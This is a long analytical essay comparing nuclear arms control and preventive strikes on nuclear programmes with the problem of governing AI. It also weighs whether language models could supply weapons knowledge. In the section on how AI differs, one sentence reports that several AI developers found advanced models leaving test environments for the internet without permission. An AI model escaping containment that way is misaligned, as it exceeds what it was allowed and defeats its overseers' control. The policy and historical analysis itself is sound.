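In the 1970s the House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, a history of the plan, and recommended its lessons to the officials preparing for the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). By then the negotiators had found ways around the problems of 1946. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so neither country had to stop building before the other. Each could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, without foreign inspectors on the ground.

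| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles | Satellites and other remote methods | Ran for five years; both sides kept to it afterwards |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250 | Remote methods and counting rules | The United States never ratified it and dropped its limits in 1986 |
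| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads by an agreed formula | Inspections, exchanges of data and missile-test signals | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 1,550 warheads | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data | In force from 2011 to 2026 |

The early agreements limited launchers because silos and submarines, unlike warheads, are big enough to see from space. SALT I put no limit on warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several to each missile, and over the next decade they added thousands of warheads to their arsenals without breaking the agreement.

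Later treaties narrowed the gap with counting rules. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. START I assigned each type a fixed number of warheads, whatever a particular missile had on board. New START instead counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles. Inspectors picked a missile at short notice, and the host country opened its nose but kept the warheads covered, so that inspectors could count them without learning how they were made. A bomber still counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count.

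The treaties could work despite such gaps because a few extra warheads made little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country has a secure second-strike capability. A country that cheated would have had to hide hundreds of missiles to gain a real advantage, and inspectors had a good chance of noticing that many.

Most of these agreements ended for political reasons rather than because the parties could no longer count each other's weapons. SALT II stalled in the Senate, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chance of ratification. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The exception is the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, a charge Russia denied.

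The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes much of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck, though supporters of arms control often credit it with helping to prevent one. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The crisis came ten years before SALT I, so that treaty could hardly have prevented it. But the superpowers set up their hotline in 1963, which suggests that the fright helped produce the agreements.

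### How AI differs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also held it up as a model, as Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, discuss a similar proposal from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. An "IAEA for AI" usually means an independent body of experts with wide powers to inspect AI developers. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at DeepMind, has proposed a system closer to the NPT, in which only countries with adequate regulation at home could own powerful AI chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI with nuclear technology.

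Inspectors have less to count in AI than in nuclear weapons programs. They can weigh uranium and check the result against a facility's records, but AI has no single ingredient like that. Developers make a model from data, algorithms, skilled work and computer chips, and only the chips are objects that inspectors can count.

A finished AI model is even harder to track. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. This would make disarmament very hard to verify. When South Africa gave up its bombs, IAEA inspectors could compare its production records with the remaining enriched uranium. A government that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a few disks, and inspectors could not prove that every copy was gone.

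AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, which is good for electricity, medicine, research and weapons, while AI is spreading through nearly every industry. Horowitz and Kahn think this makes the nuclear model conceptually flawed, and they worry that it encourages false hopes of controlling the spread of AI models. Countries that renounced the bomb could still have nuclear power, but a country that renounced advanced AI might have to give up a good part of its future economic growth. It is hard to see what the leading powers could offer in exchange.

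Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to arms control than it looks. Companies develop most advanced AI and move faster than regulators, whereas governments designed and built nuclear weapons. But the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a mostly private industry, because each member state passes laws that bind its own companies. A lack of political will at home may be a bigger obstacle. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than pursuing international frameworks. The events of 1946 give this view some support. Zaidi and Dafoe found that a fight in Congress over civilian or military control of American nuclear energy became entangled with the debate on international control. The fight made that debate more partisan and took up the time of the scientists campaigning for international control.

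Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few chief executives of private companies to release AI models that might eventually harm millions. The comparison is a useful warning about concentrated power, though she acknowledges that a model's harm would come later and through other people's misuse.

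Finally, no AI disaster has frightened people as Hiroshima did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, and the reports alarmed Washington. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that such incidents are unlikely to sustain political pressure for long, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage. This is probably right, but the history does not show that a disaster would be enough to produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within seventeen months of Hiroshima, while the memory was fresh. The bombing frightened people into considering international control, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed his own bomb.

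### The dead zone and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think an AI treaty faces a deeper problem than any one of these differences. In their view, whether governments can agree to limit a technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces.

Most military ships and aircraft are easy to tell from civilian ones. A bomber does not look much like an airliner, so a treaty can limit bombers without airport inspections. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors could also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the economy, so governments could let inspectors into a nuclear power station without revealing much about their tanks or other industries.

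AI has both problems. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army. To check which, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which could reveal a great deal about the host's military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections good enough to catch cheating would expose too much for the host to accept. They conclude that an IAEA for AI could not work for the general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing earlier work by Vaynman, explain the Soviet refusal of 1946 in much the same way.

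Vaynman and Volpe want to keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI. Governments have done this before with other technologies, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. Outsiders could then easily tell the two apart.

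For AI, the rules might require military systems to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and produce reasoning that people can follow and audit. Vaynman and Volpe don't expect a global treaty to set such rules, and they think AI is too widely spread for the United States to impose them alone or with China. They propose a cartel of the leading states and companies, which would agree on standards and make them a condition of supplying military AI or security guarantees to others. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that kept sensitive nuclear technology from India until granting it an exemption in 2008.

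Companies might join out of self-interest. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies that ignored the rules could lose sales to governments, which are big customers.

A government could cheat the cartel by leaving off the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe propose audits and monitoring of the places where developers build military AI, but these would mainly cover systems that members had declared. IAEA inspections in Iraq had the same gap before 1991, and a model would be easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

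Vaynman and Volpe admit that their cartel needs a world in which no state can keep a secret lead for long and cheating brings no large advantage. In particular, reaching strong AI first must not let a state eliminate its rivals. They think these conditions are likely to hold because they expect the United States and China to stay roughly level and breakthroughs to become public quickly. If they are wrong, the temptation to cheat could be too great for anyone to join. The cartel would therefore be least likely to work in the situation that worries governments most, when one of them seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

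### Counting chips instead

Other researchers think inspectors could monitor AI by focusing on the computers. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification in 2023 for its lessons about AI, and concluded that with enough preparation the difficulties of monitoring AI would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed.

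Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, sketched how this could work in the same year. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could later check some of the snapshots against those records to confirm that the developer had followed the rules. Ideally the checks would reveal little else, just as covers hid the design of warheads during New START inspections.

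This approach avoids part of the dead-zone problem. If a treaty limited the size of all training projects, inspectors would not need to decide whether a given model was civilian or military. The Acheson-Lilienthal report used the same logic when it proposed to take uranium refining away from every country, whatever its intentions. A limit on training would disrupt more than that proposal would have, because there was no civilian nuclear industry in 1946, while large training projects are run by some of the world's biggest companies.

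Vaynman and Volpe doubt that chips offer enough control. They say AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export restrictions. DeepSeek did more with fewer chips than outsiders expected, but it trained the models that made it famous on American-designed chips that it could buy legally at the time. Its success therefore doesn't show that a company can do without chips.

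Even so, developers would respond to a limit on chips or on the size of training projects by trying to get more out of every chip, much as both sides responded to SALT I's limit on launchers by putting more warheads on each one. Better algorithms are also much harder to detect than extra warheads. The treaty would need frequent revision. It would also do little about existing models, since running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original.

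Small violations could also matter more than they did under the nuclear treaties. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Fifty hidden warheads would not have upset the nuclear balance, but a single hidden training project might produce a model well ahead of any rival's. Inspectors would have to catch nearly all large training projects quickly.

Countries would again disagree about the order of the steps. A country that was behind would see a limit on training as a way to keep it behind, and the leader would hesitate to stop while it was ahead or to be the first to open its data centres to inspectors. The superpowers agreed to SALT I when they were roughly equal, and a similar balance would make an AI agreement easier. But governments can't be sure they are equal if companies keep their best models private.

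The SALT negotiators could also use satellites that both countries had already built for spying. AI inspectors have nothing as well tested. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and a co-author, 2026) urges experts to start the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification specialists. It also warns that definitions are both tedious and critical. An AI treaty would have to settle what counts as an advanced chip and where one training project ends and the next begins, and developers would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

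## Attacks on nuclear programmes, from Iraq to Iran

Governments that did not trust treaties or inspectors have sometimes tried to stop a rival's nuclear programme by force. The earliest attacks targeted Germany's supply of heavy water, a material some reactors need, from a plant in occupied Norway. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, recounts that a British commando raid failed in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany in 1944. Germany had given up any serious attempt at a bomb by 1943, so the later attacks did little to prevent one. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had started for other reasons.

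### China, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent one. His officials' options included dropping tactical nuclear weapons on Chinese nuclear plants and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

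In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's government again considered attacking China's nuclear plants. A State Department study argued that an attack would put the plants out of action for a few years at best, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risk. In September Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

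The Soviet Union considered an attack of its own in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Soviet forces struck China's nuclear sites, and got no encouragement. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, and if an attack had missed a few weapons, China could have used them to destroy a Soviet city. The threat helped bring China to border talks that autumn, but China went on building its arsenal.

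Kennedy feared that China's communist government would become more aggressive once it had the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) use his fear as an example in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* and say that such concerns tend to be overblown.

### Osirak and what Iraq did next

In 1976 France sold Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, for peaceful use under IAEA safeguards. Israel believed it served a secret weapons programme. Iranian jets bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs and caused another Holocaust. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started running,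 because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown.

France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, and Iraq never got a replacement. Those who call the raid a success point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. The History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* takes a middle position. It argues that the raid delayed Saddam without changing his mind, since Iraqi scientists made real progress on weapon design in the 1980s but lacked fissile material.

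Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, disputes much of this. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, she argues that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme and forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment. The programme was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), she says Iraq wanted to learn skills at Osirak that it could use later if it acquired a more suitable reactor free of inspectors. It did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself.

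Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam could have used Osirak to make bombs, the raid set him back many years. That would have been difficult, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. The Iraqi evidence therefore favours Braut-Hegghammer, at least on what the raid led Iraq to do. It can't show that Saddam would never have started a weapons programme if Israel had left the reactor alone. He was at war with Iran, and his enemy Israel had nuclear weapons, so he might well have ordered one anyway.

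The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the Iraqi programme, but bombing destroyed only part of it. American aircraft heavily damaged some plants, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the United States did not know about them. UN and IAEA inspectors then spent years finding and dismantling what was left, which they could do only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. In January 1993, after Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that had survived the war largely intact.

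### A reactor in Syria and software at Natanz

Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor that September, before it began operating.

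Syria did not strike back. It denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed the site, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Al-Kibar is the best case for preventive bombing, but Syria had relied on North Korea for its only important plant and had little to rebuild with.

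Stuxnet, a malicious computer program, was an attempt to cause a similar delay without bombs. It infected the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Press reports and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

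In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to its programme range from almost nothing to about two years. The 2015 agreement, in which Iran limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions, took about 13,000 centrifuges out of use and let inspectors confirm it. But President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

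Later covert attacks seem to have hardened Iran's policy. After gunmen killed Iran's best-known nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020, parliament passed a law that ended the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. In April 2021 an explosion at Natanz damaged centrifuges, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. Iran may have wanted to take both steps anyway, to press Washington to lift sanctions, but the attacks gave it the occasion. Inspectors now worry about the 60% uranium it went on to make.

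### Sixteen attacks, 1942 to 2007

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) is the main attempt to measure whether such attacks work. Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Attacks during wars between states were less effective, because many missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

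They also found that the attacks that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the target was close to a bomb. International law gives the least support to an attack at that stage, because the threat is not yet imminent. A government that waits until it has a better legal case will probably face a programme that is harder to stop.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar. Israel carried out both, and each targeted programme had one crucial plant.

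States have also considered bombing other nuclear programmes but not done so. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 American officials were ready to risk a war to stop North Korea, until a deal froze its reactor for some years. In the 1970s the Soviet Union proposed that the United States join it in attacking a South African plant, but Washington did not take up the idea. All three target countries went on to build nuclear weapons, as China had, while Iraq and Syria, which were bombed, did not. This comparison seems to favour bombing, but China and North Korea were also much more dangerous to attack, and attackers' preference for easier targets would make bombing look more effective than it is.

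In a separate study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined when states attack, using every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not generally hold states back. They were more likely to attack if they believed the other country might use the bomb or become more aggressive. This pattern looks less clear in individual decisions. Fuhrmann writes that the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials feared international condemnation.

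Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. They also doubted that an attack would work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and had the trained people to rebuild quickly. The first forecast held for more than a decade. In 2024 Israel and Iran began to strike each other's territory directly, and the following year Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

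### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites. Both said they aimed to keep Iran from getting a bomb. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, three of them enrichment plants. It also lists a damaged reactor that was unfinished. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except the one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen.

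The uranium was harder to destroy. Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including the roughly 440 kilograms at 60%. The Arms Control Association judges in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the 60% material probably survived. Iran had kept some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and by February 2026 commercial satellite images reviewed by the IAEA showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. The IAEA asked to go in and check, but Iran refused.

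Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo on a way to bring inspectors back, but it cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding that Iran account for its uranium. Iran told the agency in February that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

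The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The strikes damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, wrecked a heavy water plant and hit a structure about 350 metres from the power reactor at Bushehr. The heaviest fighting ended in April. Shafaq News reported in June, citing Reuters, that the IAEA's assessment of the programme had undergone no major change after three months of war.

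Trump said in 2025 that the first strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. That may be close to the truth for the big enrichment plants, but the claim does not account for the uranium. Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment, but inspectors can't check. Before June 2025 they were visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In 2026 they had visited only the Bushehr power station by mid-November. They have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they don't know how many spare centrifuges Iran has. In November the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

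Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, reported on 13 November that the agency could not rule out diversion of declared material. He suggested that inspectors return in gradual steps. Iran refused regular monitoring under present conditions and argued that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Both rounds of bombing followed IAEA findings, so the agency will struggle to dispel that suspicion even if its inspectors did nothing improper.

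Iranian politicians have also threatened to leave the NPT. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that members of parliament put forward a withdrawal bill the same month. The chairman of parliament's security committee said that the state as a whole would decide whether to leave, and that parliament would act quickly after that decision, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, has said Iran might leave the treaty in response to threats. For now the bill is useful to the government as a warning, but it would no longer serve that purpose if parliament passed it.

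In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer expected the effects of an attack to depend on how advanced the target's nuclear programme was. A country just starting out might decide that rebuilding was too expensive. One that could already make fissile material would rebuild faster and might want the bomb more, especially if its leaders had been undecided. She named Iran as an example and warned that an attack could speed up its programme. Public evidence from late 2026 does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb. But it is too early to say she was wrong, because Iraq's secret programme went largely undetected for ten years and Iran has blocked most inspections for less than two.

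### How other governments read the attacks

Governments disagree about who is to blame for the loss of inspections. The vote to refer Iran to the Security Council passed with 23 of the board's 35 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against. China says the attacks on safeguarded sites severely damaged the non-proliferation system (Al-Ahed News, *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

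A government considering a bomb could conclude that inspections offer little protection. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran while it was in the NPT, had inspectors at its declared plants and had no bomb. North Korea expelled its inspectors, tested a nuclear weapon and has not been bombed. But Iran was unusual. According to the IAEA, it is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. A country with ordinary power reactors has little reason to expect a similar attack, though a war nearby could still harm it. Grossi told the IAEA's board that a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May 2026, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup power.

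States that have already decided to hide nuclear work will probably move it deeper underground. Iraq dispersed and concealed its programme after 1981, and other states, including Iran, copied that approach, according to *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November 2026 that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

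### When an attack bought time

Attacks caused the clearest delays when the target had few important sites and the attacker knew where they were. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. The 2025 strikes on Iran showed that a powerful air force can wreck several large plants in under two weeks, including one under a mountain, so the number of sites matters less than it did. An attacker still can't bomb a workshop or a store of uranium that it can't find. If AI makes such places easier to hide, bombing will become less useful even against small programmes.

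Attackers were also more willing to strike when the target could not retaliate. Iraq was tied down by its war with Iran in 1981, and Syria pretended that nothing important had happened. The programmes that were not attacked belonged to countries that could retaliate. China already had nuclear weapons in 1969, and North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul in 1994. Iran could also retaliate, and it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025. Israel and the United States accepted that risk, so the ability to retaliate does not protect a country whose enemies are frightened enough.

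The attacks caused the longest delays in Iraq and Syria, which had bought their reactors from abroad and could not easily buy others. Iran makes its own centrifuges. Bombing can destroy its plants, but the knowledge of how to rebuild survives unless the attacker also kills the engineers, which Israel has tried to do. Iran's surviving 60% enriched uranium further shortens the time it needs to make a weapon, because most of the enrichment needed for weapons grade is already done.

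Even a long delay may not be enough if the target still wants a bomb. Iraq came close to building one in the ten years after Osirak, until a war over Kuwait stopped it. Braut-Hegghammer recommends using the delay to negotiate, and notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya have each offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 under such a deal, without an attack on its nuclear sites. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its bombs.

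## Language models and the knowledge needed to build a bomb

Bombing can wreck a nuclear plant but leaves most of the engineers' knowledge intact. A government that has never had a weapons programme must first acquire that knowledge, and a capable language model might teach it. How much this would matter depends on whether lack of knowledge is what stops such governments. Two historical cases seem to conflict on this point. In the 1960s a few American physicists with no weapons experience designed a workable bomb from published sources. Libya spent two decades and a great deal of money on a programme and bought designs and equipment, but never got an enrichment plant running.

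### Three physicists and a library

In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, assigned two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb without using secret information. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. Analysts had once asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France did in 1960, they began to worry about an unknown number, N, of others. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left.

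The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three, with the physicists working only part-time, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). In 1967 and 1968 Dobson and Selden presented the results to the CIA and other agencies. They learned whether their design was any good only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

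When Frank was asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because the laboratory recruited selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use the laboratory's computers and, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But they chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

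The experiment stopped at a paper design. Its report estimated what a small country would have to spend on the weapon, and making the plutonium was by far the largest expense. The plants would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time, plus $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred employees, compared with the three people who produced the design.

Under one of the rules, the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because Livermore feared that an experienced designer would give away the answer with a raised eyebrow. They therefore had nobody to tell them when they were on the wrong track. A language model might have helped by giving that sort of feedback, if it knew enough to recognise the mistake.

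### What Libya bought

Libya's enrichment work began in the early 1980s, when a foreign expert started helping its technicians develop centrifuges. He left in 1992 without producing a working one. In 1984 Libyan officials met A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had brought centrifuge technology home from a job in Europe and later sold it through a black-market network. Khan offered to sell it to Libya, but the official he spoke to thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes what happened after Libya returned to Khan's network in 1995.

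The network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, along with parts for 200 more. Libya did not run one successfully until about October 2000. Its technicians then began connecting centrifuges into cascades, the linked groups that an enrichment plant needs, but they had not finished one by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Large quantities of parts for these arrived from December 2002, but no rotating parts. The network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Libya said it never worked on them, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the weapon components.

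Libya failed partly because it lacked skill, but a UN embargo also left some equipment sitting in a warehouse in Dubai, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). David Albright, a nuclear analyst, told the paper that Khan's network was about to provide expertise on site when Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003. With experienced foreigners in the plant and the missing parts, Libya might have got further. But its earlier record was poor even allowing for the embargo. The Washington Institute found that a shortage of nuclear expertise had also kept Libya from making full use of its Soviet-built research centre at Tajura.

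Separating design from production makes the two cases easier to reconcile. Dobson and Selden had to understand how a bomb works and do the calculations, while Libya had to build and run thousands of delicate machines, and struggled even when it had the machines and instructions. The IAEA noted with concern that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easy to spread. This helped the sellers, but Libya still needed people who could use the information.

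### Skill that does not travel on paper

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give the best-known account of this problem in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which a person can pass on in a document or computer file. They conclude from the history of nuclear programmes and designers' memories that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If every designer retired without training a successor, the bomb would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A later generation would have to redo much of the work instead of copying it.

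The Manhattan Project's own physicists underestimated the engineering needed to build a bomb. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks.

Even access to another laboratory's secrets may not be enough to build a working bomb. When Livermore opened in 1952, it had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two test devices fizzled. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that one did not knock down the tower it stood on. Livermore's designers were trying new materials and methods, so their failure is weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a country to copy an old design. Pakistan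 is a closer comparison. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, yet this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

In a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis says he thinks a lack of tacit knowledge usually delays a programme without stopping it. A newcomer fails more often at first, spends more and takes longer. The Soviet Union and Britain both had these problems, even though Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war. Governments can also hire experienced people from abroad, as Dennis believes Iran did with a former Soviet weapons scientist.

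He also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever. When PCR, a technique for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Today laboratories buy a machine that does it. Parts of a nuclear programme could become easier in the same way, especially those that civilian industry also needs and has reason to automate.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who disputed the success of the Osirak raid in her work on Iraq, has another explanation for Libya's failure. She argues in War on the Rocks that dictators such as Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein weaken their state's institutions to keep power in their own hands. The state then can't plan or review a complicated project, and its leader may believe the programme is going well when nothing works. In her view, as summarised in CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam split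 the Iraqi state into competing pieces, while Gaddafi tried to do without a state, which was worse for his nuclear programme.

If she is right, better technical advice would have helped Libya only a little. A model can explain why a centrifuge keeps failing, but somebody has to ask it, believe the answer and get the money and parts to fix the problem. A model could also help a dictator who distrusts his scientists check their progress reports, but it would depend on data from those same scientists.

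### What AI developers have measured

The system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Outside experts found that the model could save a weapons-maker time by turning up public information that was hard to find, but that access to it was not enough on its own to make a weapon. They also found that its answers were often vague or wrong. These findings are old by the standards of AI, and developers have since released little about nuclear weapons that outsiders could compare with them.

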